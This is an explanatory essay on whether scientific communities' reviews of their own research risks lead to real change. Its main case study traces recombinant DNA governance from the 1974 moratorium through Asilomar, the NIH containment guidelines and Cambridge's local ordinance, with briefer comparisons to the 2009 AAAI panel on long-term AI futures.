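# Do scientific societies' reviews of their own field's risks change anything?

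## What a field's own risk review is, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Scientists have several times reviewed the dangers of their own research and published their conclusions. Molecular biologists did so in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Stem cell researchers, nanotechnologists, particle physicists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers followed, and biologists have been doing so again since 2024. Some of these reviews led to rules that laboratories followed for decades. In others, scientists told the public that there was little to fear, and it is hard to identify anything laboratories did differently afterwards.

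Two meetings at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, show how much such reviews can vary. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists agreed on which recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead and with what precautions. Sixteen months later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, replaced that advice with stricter guidelines. According to NIH (1976), these applied from the day they were announced to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also met at Asilomar, partly for the symbolism. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote of the "overall comfort of scientists" about the more radical fears, such as people losing control of intelligent machines.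 They recommended more research and some public outreach, but their report set no rules for laboratories.

A fair judgment of the two reviews has to separate what each one says, what people then do about it, and whether anyone is safer as a result. Calling the first a success and the second a failure would be too simple. Horvitz and Selman warned against pushing the comparison, because the biologists of 1975 had just acquired a startling new power and, in Horvitz and Selman's view, AI researchers had not.

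### Who does the reviewing, and who can make it stick

A self-review is a study of a field's risks that people who work in the field begin and mostly carry out. The 1975 Asilomar meeting fits this definition. Its chair, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, had planned one of the experiments that first raised concern, and he settled the final invitation list, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH director who issued the 1976 guidelines. The definition includes "mostly" because few such reviews exclude outsiders entirely. A few lawyers and sixteen journalists were also invited to Asilomar.

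A scientific society is a membership organization for researchers in one field. AAAI is one, and it says its president commissioned the panel. Societies can write codes of ethics for their members, but Sundaram (2023) finds in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that these mostly cover the conduct of research itself, including plagiarism and the consent of research participants.

Rules usually need someone else to enforce them. A gatekeeper is a funder, journal, conference or large customer that can refuse researchers something they need, as NIH could refuse grants. Gatekeepers can also be private. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* describes how American fire insurers came to require certification from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body. Certification was formally optional, but manufacturers who went without it lost market share.

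Soft law means rules without legal force, such as guidelines, codes and principles. The NIH guidelines were soft law, but they show that the term can mislead. No statute contained them, yet an agency could require researchers who took federal money to follow them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). However, the original version bound only research that NIH supported.

Then there is the threat that government will write the rules if the field does not. One example was Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a federal commission on biology, like the ones that regulated atomic energy. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the bill looked likely to succeed for a considerable time before it died in a House committee. Maurer calls this kind of threat the "shadow of hierarchy", a term from political science, and adds that people who want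 private standards have often exaggerated it for their own purposes. So a scientist's warning that politicians are about to step in is weak evidence that they are.

The reviews differ in who convened them, and "scientific society" describes only some of those bodies. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, called the 1975 meeting. Membership societies produced the stem cell guidelines and the AAAI panel. In nanotechnology, an advocacy group called the Foresight Institute drew up guidelines, and particle collider laboratories commissioned reviews of machines they were building or about to switch on. A laboratory can act immediately on a finding about its own machine, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavorable one. An advocacy group can write any guidelines it likes but has to find someone willing to enforce them.

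### Five outcomes, and the evidence for each

"Did the review change anything?" runs together several outcomes that need different evidence.

1. Discussion: researchers meet, or argue in print, about the danger. Programmes, attendance lists and published letters show this.
2. Published text: the review produces a document that outsiders can read. What matters is how definite its advice is.
3. Adoption by someone with power: a gatekeeper or a government makes the advice a condition of something researchers want. The evidence is a dated decision by a body that can say no.
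4. Changed practice: researchers do their work differently. Inspection records, new equipment, postponed experiments and the methods sections of papers can all show it.
5. Reduced harm: fewer people fall ill, or fewer accidents happen, than would have without the review. The evidence has to include some estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

Reviews vary a good deal in how specific they are. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched kinds of experiment to four levels of precaution, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the lowest level to air locks and compulsory showers at the highest. An inspector could have checked whether a laboratory complied, but there is no similar way to check whether a field has shown the "increased sensitivity" that Horvitz and Selman hoped for. Vague advice may still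 do some good, but it makes the third and fourth outcomes very hard to detect even when they occur.

Adoption must also be traceable to the review, since a funder might have acted without it. The link is clear for recombinant DNA. NIH announced that its guidelines replaced the Asilomar recommendations, and Fredrickson records that an NIH committee had adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting closed.

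People can agree to a rule and then not follow it. In the early 1970s NIH approved a policy to share certain hybrid viruses with outside laboratories only if the recipients signed a memorandum about the hazards. Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers "failed to live up to the agreement."

Maurer describes Carl Shapiro's economic model of this problem. Firms that keep a high standard earn a premium from customers. A firm that only pretends to keep it collects the premium and saves the cost until somebody catches it. The standard survives if customers watch so closely that cheating earns nothing, or if the premium is worth more over the long run than the one-time gain from cheating. If the premium is $p$ a year, the discount rate is $r$ and the one-time gain is $g$, the second condition is roughly $p/r > g$. In a laboratory, $p$ might be continued grant money and $g$ the value of beating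 a rival into print. A guideline that nobody monitors and no funder backs meets neither condition, so it depends on conscience and reputation. Those matter in science, but the virus memorandum suggests they are not always enough.

NIH seems to have recognized the difficulty. Its director planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, meaning the equipment, procedures and weakened organisms that stop an experiment from escaping. That would give editors a small part in enforcement and leave a written record of what laboratories did.

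### When no disaster follows

Reduced harm is the outcome people care about most and the hardest to show. If a field adopts rules and nothing terrible happens, the rules may have worked or the danger may never have existed, and the record would look the same either way.

Let $p_0$ be the chance that one experiment causes a serious accident without the rules, and $p_1$ the chance with them. Over $N$ experiments, the rules prevent about $N(p_0 - p_1)$ accidents. But experiments done under the rules give us evidence only about $p_1$. If a million independent experiments pass without an accident, $p_1$ is probably below about three in a million. $p_0$ could still be one in a thousand, in which case the rules prevented about a thousand accidents, or it could equal $p_1$, in which case they prevented none.

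Recombinant DNA is the usual example. Twenty years after Asilomar, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had carried out "literally millions of experiments" without incident. In their view, this was because the people who had argued in the 1970s that the work posed no risk at all were right, not because the guidelines had worked. They also had some evidence about $p_0$. NIH had relaxed its rules as knowledge accumulated, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them, yet no documented hazard to public health had appeared. That is close to a trial without the rules, but regulators presumably freed the experiments that looked safest first, so it is weaker evidence about the ones they kept under control.

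The awkward result is that the most admired of all self-reviews does very well on adoption and practice and may have prevented little or no harm. It doesn't follow that the scientists were wrong to be careful. Fredrickson insisted that anyone judging Asilomar must leave out the later absence of accidents, and must just as strictly leave out the later medical benefits, because the participants could know neither. His rule is the right one for deciding whether they acted sensibly. It can't settle whether they made anyone safer, because that depends on exactly the evidence he excludes. (Fredrickson, Berg and Singer all had a hand in the events they were assessing, which is worth remembering when they come out of it well.)

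### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

The main argument for letting scientists review their own field is that they hear about an experiment before it happens and can often tell which part of it is new. Sundaram connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer while people still know little about its effects. If only insiders know enough to worry at that stage, a system that relies on outsiders to raise concerns will tend to act late.

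Maurer's best example is older than Asilomar. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb, and two years later he began asking colleagues to keep results from Nazi Germany. Most resisted. In the spring of 1939, he and a few allies nearly persuaded the key laboratories to delay publication together, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris feared that others would publish if he held back, so he published. The Columbia University group then published too. After war broke out in Europe, physicists asked the US War Department to impose censorship, but it refused and told them to do it themselves. In 1940 Gregory Breit, working through the National Academy of Sciences, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them, and publication stopped.

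The embargo changed practice with hardly any published text, so the five outcomes don't have to occur in order. Maurer argues that it also deprived German scientists of results that would have shown them an easier route to plutonium. That would mean the embargo reduced harm, which is a bold claim because it attributes so much to a few missing papers. Scientists in the field had seen the danger years before any government did, but competition among them wrecked their first attempt to act on it.

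The reviewers have more than competition at stake. If they find serious danger, they may lose grants, years of work and the freedom to choose their experiments. Sundaram asks whether the Asilomar scientists were "merely forestalling more severe external regulation", and Fredrickson's account gives the suspicion some support. When lawyers told the meeting about legal liability and the agencies that might take charge, the scientists became more determined to finish with an agreement of their own. Maurer remarks that if the trucking industry had asked for similar regulation, journalists would have accused it of trying to capture the regulator. Some scientists objected at the time, including molecular biologists who signed an open letter to the meeting from the group Science for the People. The signatories wrote that their profession could not wisely regulate the work alone.

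A self-interested review can still be useful. Fear of regulation can push scientists to accept stricter rules than they otherwise would, and it probably did in 1975. The bigger worry is that insiders will do only enough to satisfy politicians.

Surveys suggest that scientists do not always play down the risks of their own work. On nanotechnology, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) reported that the public was more concerned than experts and industry. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared two national surveys and found that scientists were more concerned about certain risks. Which group worries more seems to depend on the hazard and on which experts are surveyed.

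It also depends on what the experts have studied, because skill at building a technology is a poor guide to whether someone has studied how it might go wrong. Berg and colleagues conceded in 1975 that almost nobody knew how laboratory bacteria fared in the outside world, and that the biologists who made recombinant molecules did not generally do the experiments that would find out. AI may have a similar gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts (2025), found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know specific concepts from safety research. The least concerned were also the least familiar with those concepts. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it, and a single survey of this kind can't show which explanation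 is right.

### When a reassuring review is right

If Berg and Singer's later assessment is correct, a panel that declared recombinant DNA safe in 1975 would have been right, but it would probably have produced nothing beyond a published text. A review that ranks low on the scale of outcomes therefore hasn't necessarily failed. Where there is no danger, leaving practice unchanged is the correct result, and strict rules would waste time and money.

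Readers can judge a reassuring review by whether it gave reasons that others could check, and whether anyone checked them besides the people with the most to lose from bad news. It also helps if someone plans to repeat the review, since reassurance can go out of date as easily as alarm. Berg and colleagues wanted annual workshops to reassess the hazards because they expected some of their own estimates to be too high or too low. *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides by Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, describes the mood in 2009 as being that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. It reports that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

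## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976: from a letter of concern to a condition of funding

Each time a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA, along with any foreign DNA that someone has attached. By about 1970 biologists could see that if they spliced a gene from an animal or a virus into a bacterium, the bacterium would multiply it, and they would have enough of the gene to study. The obvious choice was *Escherichia coli*, the standard bacterium in laboratory genetics. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

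Biologists get foreign DNA into a bacterium by joining it to a vector, a piece of DNA that the bacterium will copy. The common vectors were plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria).

### The experiment Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wanted to see whether the virus could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells, and his graduate student Janet Mertz wondered whether bacteria would reproduce the viral DNA. Millions of people had already received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccine, apparently without harm, though nobody had yet looked thoroughly for ill effects.

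Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object that it would put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. According to Fredrickson, Berg consulted other colleagues and decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His group still built the hybrid molecule in 1972, as Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of how scientists handled the risk.

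Berg's decision bound no one else, and the technique was about to become much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence. Mertz then found that the cut ends stick to those of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Splicing had been slow, specialised work, but now a laboratory could do it with a shared enzyme.

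In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier, less famous meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the viruses had caused a human cancer. The proceedings, which do not mention recombinant DNA, show that the participants disagreed widely about risk in general. Francis Black of Yale suggested that the lives cancer research could save might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead might easily be people with no part in the work.

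### Two letters

The worry about recombinant DNA became public through a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small, informal summer meetings in New England. At the June 1973 conference on nucleic acids, Boyer said that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. That afternoon Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, two researchers from Cambridge, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards.

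In about half an hour on the last morning of the conference, the participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines". They also agreed to publish the request, and *Science* printed it in September. Singer and Söll wrote that the new hybrids might advance knowledge and help with human illness, but that some might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

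The Academy's president passed the letter to a new division for the life sciences, and Singer suggested Berg to chair a committee. It did not meet until April 1974. By then Cohen was receiving requests for his plasmid, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some came from scientists planning the kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up. Berg said he was shocked to discover this. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University told the committee that if its members had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

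None of the seven scientists at the meeting was a plasmid specialist. Cohen found this out the next day, feared that the group would single out his research area, and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg invited him to sign the group's letter instead, and later added Boyer and two Stanford colleagues, David Hogness and Ronald Davis. The Academy's president, meanwhile, insisted that the document not look like a private note among friends, so the group became an official Academy committee.

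The eleven signatories published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) in July. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- Building new self-replicating plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form toxins, where those strains lacked it. This included new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations already existed in nature.
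- Joining all or part of the DNA of tumour-causing or other animal viruses to self-replicating DNA, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

The letter's signers asked only for caution with a much larger group of experiments. They said scientists should "carefully" weigh any plan to join animal DNA to plasmids or phages, because many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. This distinction suited Cohen, Boyer, Hogness and Davis, who had all worked on putting toad or fruit-fly DNA into *E. coli* and could continue that work. But self-interest only partly explains where the signers drew the line, because the letter also put off limits the antibiotic plasmids that Cohen and Boyer had pioneered.

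The signatories admitted that they were judging potential danger with little experimental evidence. They made two further requests that strongly influenced what happened next. They asked for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the pause a likely end date. They also asked the director of NIH, which funded their research, to set up a committee to test the hazards, develop safer procedures and write guidelines. NIH created the committee on 7 October 1974, four months before the meeting at Asilomar.

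### How far the pause held

Grace writes that the moratorium was "universally adhered to", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the same. This may well be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed it at the time, because the signatories had set up no inspections or register of experiments and had asked nobody to report.

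The evidence that scientists observed the pause is indirect. In August 1974 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum, and distributed hundreds of copies, pledging to stop the plasmid experiments he was doing and not to begin any with animal viruses. In France the government's research agency reviewed grants that summer and imposed a pause along the lines the Americans had proposed, so French laboratories were already subject to a funder's requirement rather than just a request. At Asilomar, people argued about whether to end the pause, which they would have had little reason to do if most of them were ignoring it.

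Biologists also had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret. They would have had to publish to receive credit, and the paper would have exposed the breach. The request covered a narrow set of experiments for seven months, in a young field whose members watched one another closely. All this makes wide compliance believable, though it doesn't rule out a few experiments that were never published.

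### Four days in February 1975

Berg's organising committee met in September 1974 and gave the technical work to three groups, which were to bring draft reports to Asilomar. Richard Novick's group covered plasmids and phages, Aaron Shatkin's covered animal viruses, and Donald Brown's covered the DNA of higher organisms. David Baltimore of MIT opened the Asilomar meeting on Monday 24 February by reminding the participants that if they failed to agree, they had no one else to turn to.

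Novick's group had written a long and cautious document that classified many kinds of experiment and set precautions for each. On Tuesday the audience attacked it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, feared that the recommendations would harden into legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They had to admit they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without the kind of restrictions Novick's group wanted, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

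Shatkin's group had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its report after dinner on the Sunday before the meeting. Most of its members thought that existing National Cancer Institute precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses were enough. Andrew Lewis of NIH, who had earlier pushed for the memorandum on sharing hybrid viruses, added his own minority report, which said that experiments with animal viruses should wait until someone had developed safer vectors. A day later the whole group signed an amended version that called for secure laboratories and safer organisms.

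That second idea, biological containment, probably did more than any other to make agreement possible. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge led a session on it on Tuesday afternoon. Using bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory protects the public even if the laboratory's filters fail or its staff break procedure and spill something. The idea also gave scientists who wanted to get on with their experiments something to build. A group of phage specialists worked late that night and had drafted a design for a safer phage by morning.

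Brown's group faced the hardest questions. Its members worried that a gene from a higher organism might make a bacterium produce a toxin, change where the bacterium could live or how virulent it was, or get into the cells of a plant or animal. They put every "shotgun" experiment in their highest hazard class. A biologist doing one cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the pieces without knowing which genes they contain. The classification dismayed many participants, because few had access to laboratories secure enough for this work. Fredrickson observes that the experiments the group wanted to restrict were also the ones that could show whether the danger was real.

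On Wednesday evening, the scientists heard from a panel of lawyers assembled by Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final word on recombinant DNA rules. The scientists kept returning to that prospect for the rest of the evening, and the organisers concluded that their draft would have to be definite. An agreed standard was presumably also useful because a laboratory could cite it if sued for negligence.

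The organisers (Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Singer and Richard Roblin of Harvard) spent the night writing a provisional statement. On Thursday morning every participant had a copy, and Berg had until noon to get their agreement. Somebody asked whether they would vote on each paragraph. Berg said he preferred something less formal, but Brenner proposed testing opinion on one point, that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. The participants also accepted that some experiments should not go ahead.

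They then argued about the details. People tried to change definitions of hazard from the floor, and one man shouted that others had "prostituted" his working group's careful statement. When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who was in favour of the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Berg asked for those against, and one observer counted about four hands. Watson, Lederberg and Cohen voted no, and Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later said they had too, which makes five.

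The vote is good evidence that almost everyone wanted to resume work under some safeguards, but weaker evidence that they agreed on which ones. Anderson, who called the participants "innocents abroad", told Fredrickson that he voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

### What the published statement asked for

The Academy approved the final text in May 1975, and journals printed it in June. Berg and colleagues based it on two principles: scientists should design containment into an experiment from the start, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. For the upper two of the four levels of precaution, they required weakened organisms as well as a secure room. For "moderate risk" experiments, the bacteria and vectors had to be appreciably less able to multiply outside the laboratory, and for "high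 risk" experiments, researchers also had to have rigorously tested that they were.

The assignments were based on guesses about what foreign DNA might contain. Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only minimal precautions, since the same combinations had presumably occurred before. DNA from cold-blooded animals could go into the safest available bacteria in a low-risk laboratory, unless the animal made something dangerous. DNA from mammals and birds called for moderate precautions because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people, especially if it came from primates.

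The statement also listed experiments to put off altogether: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. Most of what the 1974 letter had deferred could now go ahead with precautions.

Berg and colleagues offered these recommendations as a guide for individual scientists until national bodies wrote their own codes. They could not penalize anyone who ignored them. That began to change when NIH decided to use the text as interim rules.

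### Sixteen months of drafting

Many members of the NIH committee came straight from Asilomar to its first meeting, in San Francisco. Ten of the sixteen members on the roster printed with the 1976 guidelines also appear on Fredrickson's list of conference participants. They included Curtiss, who had wanted tighter restrictions than the 1974 letter proposed, and Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement. So the scientists continued to review their own field's risks inside the agency that would enforce the resulting rules.

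The committee did not find the guidelines easy to write. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the chronology. Hogness led work on the first draft, which the committee revised at Woods Hole in July 1975. Critics then wrote in, mostly to complain that the proposals were too lax. A second group, under the biophysicist Elizabeth Kutter, rewrote the proposals. In December the committee compared the three versions and voted item by item. Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that year, then held a public meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before making the final decision.

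Some of the changes made the rules stricter. The draft would have allowed researchers to release recombinant organisms outdoors after tests had shown beyond reasonable doubt that they were safe. Curtiss thought this too vague, and Fredrickson banned deliberate release for the time being. The final version also extended the bans to tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated a moderate risk, and to cells known to carry them. But Fredrickson declined to turn the guidelines straight into federal regulations, as some commentators wanted, because he expected to have to change them quickly as evidence came in.

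### Two scales of containment

NIH replaced Asilomar's single scale of containment with two and required experiments to meet a level on each. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes both. One scale, physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added limited access and special equipment to catch airborne droplets. P3 also required lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air would flow in. P4 was a sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs.

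Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, and applied to K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and does not normally colonize the human gut.

- EK1 was K-12 with existing vectors. NIH required plasmids that cannot arrange their own transfer to other bacteria, and it advised people taking antibiotics to stay away from the work, because the strain might then find it easier to establish itself.
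- EK2 was a specially weakened combination. In laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million copies of a genetic marker on the vector could survive outside special laboratory conditions.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or primates, and in other relevant environments.

The reason for using both scales is that a disaster needs several things to go wrong in succession. NIH illustrated this with a hypothetical low-risk experiment. It gave a bacterium a 1 in 100 chance of escaping, a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving after escape, and a 1 in a million chance of establishing itself somewhere it could multiply. Multiplied together, these give

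$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-12},$$

or one in a trillion. NIH had no data on the later steps, such as whether the bacterium would then make a harmful protein, so it cautiously counted them as certain.

NIH pointed out that a chance of one in a trillion has to be set against the number of bacteria in the experiment. A litre of culture at a billion bacteria per millilitre holds a trillion of them, so on these numbers one would be expected to get through. If the biologist switches to a strain with the EK2 survival rate, $10^{-8}$ replaces $10^{-4}$ in the calculation and the expected number falls from 1 to 0.0001. The inputs are invented, so the result doesn't measure the actual danger, but the calculation explains why NIH put so much weight on crippled bacteria and was unwilling to rely on physical containment alone.

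### A chicken gene under the rules

In late 1976, a biologist who wanted to clone the chicken gene for an egg-white protein would first have checked the list of forbidden experiments. Because the chicken is not a pathogen and the protein is not a toxin, the work could go ahead as long as the cells were not known to carry one of the forbidden viruses.

In a shotgun experiment, a biologist might cut up all the DNA in a chicken cell, put the pieces into *E. coli* K-12, and search for the bacterium that received the right one. For bird DNA, the guidelines required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment. P3 meant that the room needed low air pressure and controlled access. NIH estimated that installing the ventilation in an older building would cost about $200 a square foot, so a 400-square-foot laboratory would need about $80,000, plus a $5,000 safety cabinet for every three workers.

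The bacteria were harder to get than the room. NIH had to certify every EK2 system, and according to Singer, by January 1977 it had approved one weakened strain with either of two plasmids, and one modified phage. The biologist would have to use one of these, even if another vector suited the gene better.

The biologist could qualify for lower containment in two ways, both of which depended on knowing what was in the DNA. Purifying the chicken gene to 99% before putting it into bacteria lowered the requirement by one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Alternatively, the biologist could do the shotgun experiment first, isolate the right clone, and persuade NIH that it contained no harmful genes. Work on that clone could then continue at P2 and EK1.

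If the DNA had come from a monkey, the experiment would have required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the P4 option was available in practice. NIH thought fewer than 30 facilities in the country could qualify, and estimated that a new one with two small laboratories would cost about $750,000.

The table compares the treatment of five kinds of experiment at each stage.

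| Experiment | July 1974 letter | 1975 Asilomar statement | 1976 NIH guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high precautions for known human pathogens | Forbidden if the bacteria do not acquire it naturally and it could compromise a drug's use |
| Giving bacteria toxin genes | Defer | Defer | Forbidden for highly potent toxins |
| Joining animal virus DNA to a plasmid or phage | Defer | Moderate precautions and weakened organisms | P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3; forbidden for the more dangerous viruses |
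| Shotgun cloning of mammal DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate precautions and weakened organisms | P3 with EK2; for primates, P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3 |
| Releasing recombinant organisms outdoors | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Surprisingly, the funder's rules restricted the cloning of mammal DNA much more than the moratorium had. During the moratorium, a scientist could clone it after some reflection. Two years later, the same work required an expensive containment lab and a certified bacterial strain.

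### Who could refuse

NIH issued the guidelines under its general powers to support research, and Singer describes how they applied to an individual laboratory. A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the experiment's hazards, state the containment level, and include a certificate that suitable facilities, procedures and training existed. The applicant's institution had to set up a biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's biosafety committees. This committee could examine the equipment and certify that it met the standard. The panel of scientists that judged the application's merit also checked whether the containment level was right. If the panel and the applicant could not agree, the question went to the NIH advisory committee or to a new NIH office for recombinant DNA.

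A scientist who refused to comply could therefore lose the grant before the experiment began. This gave NIH far more power than the 1974 signatories, who could only appeal to their colleagues' consciences. The obvious weakness was that the local committee belonged to the institution that wanted the money, and the scientist in charge still had the main responsibility for following the rules and for reporting accidents and serious illness. NIH kept closer control of P4 laboratories, which it reviewed before funding and inspected itself.

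Practice did change. Fredrickson recalls that participants returned from Asilomar and explained the new restrictions to anxious colleagues, and that many had to ask their universities for secure facilities. NIH expected and accepted that scientists would have to postpone many permitted experiments until they had built the facilities or received the certified strains. It did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

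The guidelines also spread beyond NIH grants. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply them to their grantees. A French committee used the Asilomar recommendations to set its limits. Britain wrote its own guidelines, which were broadly similar but did not specifically prohibit any experiment. American industry was the main gap. NIH officials had briefed companies three weeks before the guidelines came out, and Singer expected most private laboratories to comply voluntarily, but NIH had no grant to withhold from a drug company that funded its own research.

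## Recombinant DNA after 1976: what the rules achieved and what the scientists left out

NIH could withhold money from the laboratories it funded, but Congress or a city council could make rules for everyone, including drug companies. National and local politicians began trying to do so almost as soon as the guidelines came out.

### A city holds its own inquiry

In early 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city required a public meeting before construction, so Harvard advertised one in a local newspaper's classified pages, calling the work a renovation and not mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan became public anyway. Several Harvard biologists objected on safety grounds, and some worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review the project. In June the *Boston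 Phoenix* put it on the cover.

Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, had often fought with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he opened a special hearing on the same evening that NIH announced its guidelines. He asked why anyone would put a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities when a P4 laboratory in an empty region might be safer. His hearing made the city's residents part of a decision that the scientists at Asilomar had treated as a matter for laboratories and funders. Cities had long had legal power to stop activities that endangered public health.

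That summer the council imposed a three-month pause on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of residents. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts sociologist who later wrote a critical history of the controversy. The board met twice a week through the autumn, heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their experiments, and held debates between advocates of rival safety rules. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than NIH required. The next month the council passed an ordinance that established a city biohazards committee and required regular inspections.

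The board remarked that its members, unlike scientists, had never had to worry about universities losing grants or researchers. Like the Asilomar scientists, they concluded that the work could go ahead with precautions. This is some evidence that the scientists had not simply voted for their own convenience, although the board started from the NIH guidelines and depended on scientists to explain the technique.

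Other towns followed, and Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024. These rules mattered most to private companies, which soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use. In June 1982 a technician at the Cambridge firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the company was negotiating with the city over a pilot plant. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president still sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from city officials. NIH could not have penalized the firm.

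Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry grow, because investors and lenders could see what a town would allow before they paid for a building. The rules did not drive the industry away, but the region's universities would have attracted biotechnology firms in any case, so it is hard to tell how much the rules helped.

### The bills that failed

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing statutes could not cover all the recombinant DNA research it wanted to regulate, and it recommended a new law. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, describes this in its 1981 report on applied genetics. The threat of outside regulation therefore came from federal agencies as well as from Senator Kennedy and a few other legislators. States and towns were also drafting bills, and some opponents asked the courts to forbid the experiments entirely.

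The push for legislation was strongest after Asilomar and after NIH had acted, though scientists sometimes credit Asilomar with saving them from legislation. Fredrickson even thought the scientists had put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. They had, after all, told the public there might be a danger.

None of the federal bills became law. The NIH rules gave Congress a reason to wait, and new evidence was making the danger look smaller. Grace reports that Berg believes the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban, and Xconomy reports that politicians feared Japan would capture a valuable industry if America hesitated. Because all of this happened within a few years, it is hard to say how much the scientists' own restraint contributed.

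### What persuaded NIH to relax

The strict 1976 rules were based on two worries about *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain most researchers used. One was that foreign DNA might turn it into a dangerous germ. The other was that bacteria carrying tumour virus DNA might infect people with the virus.

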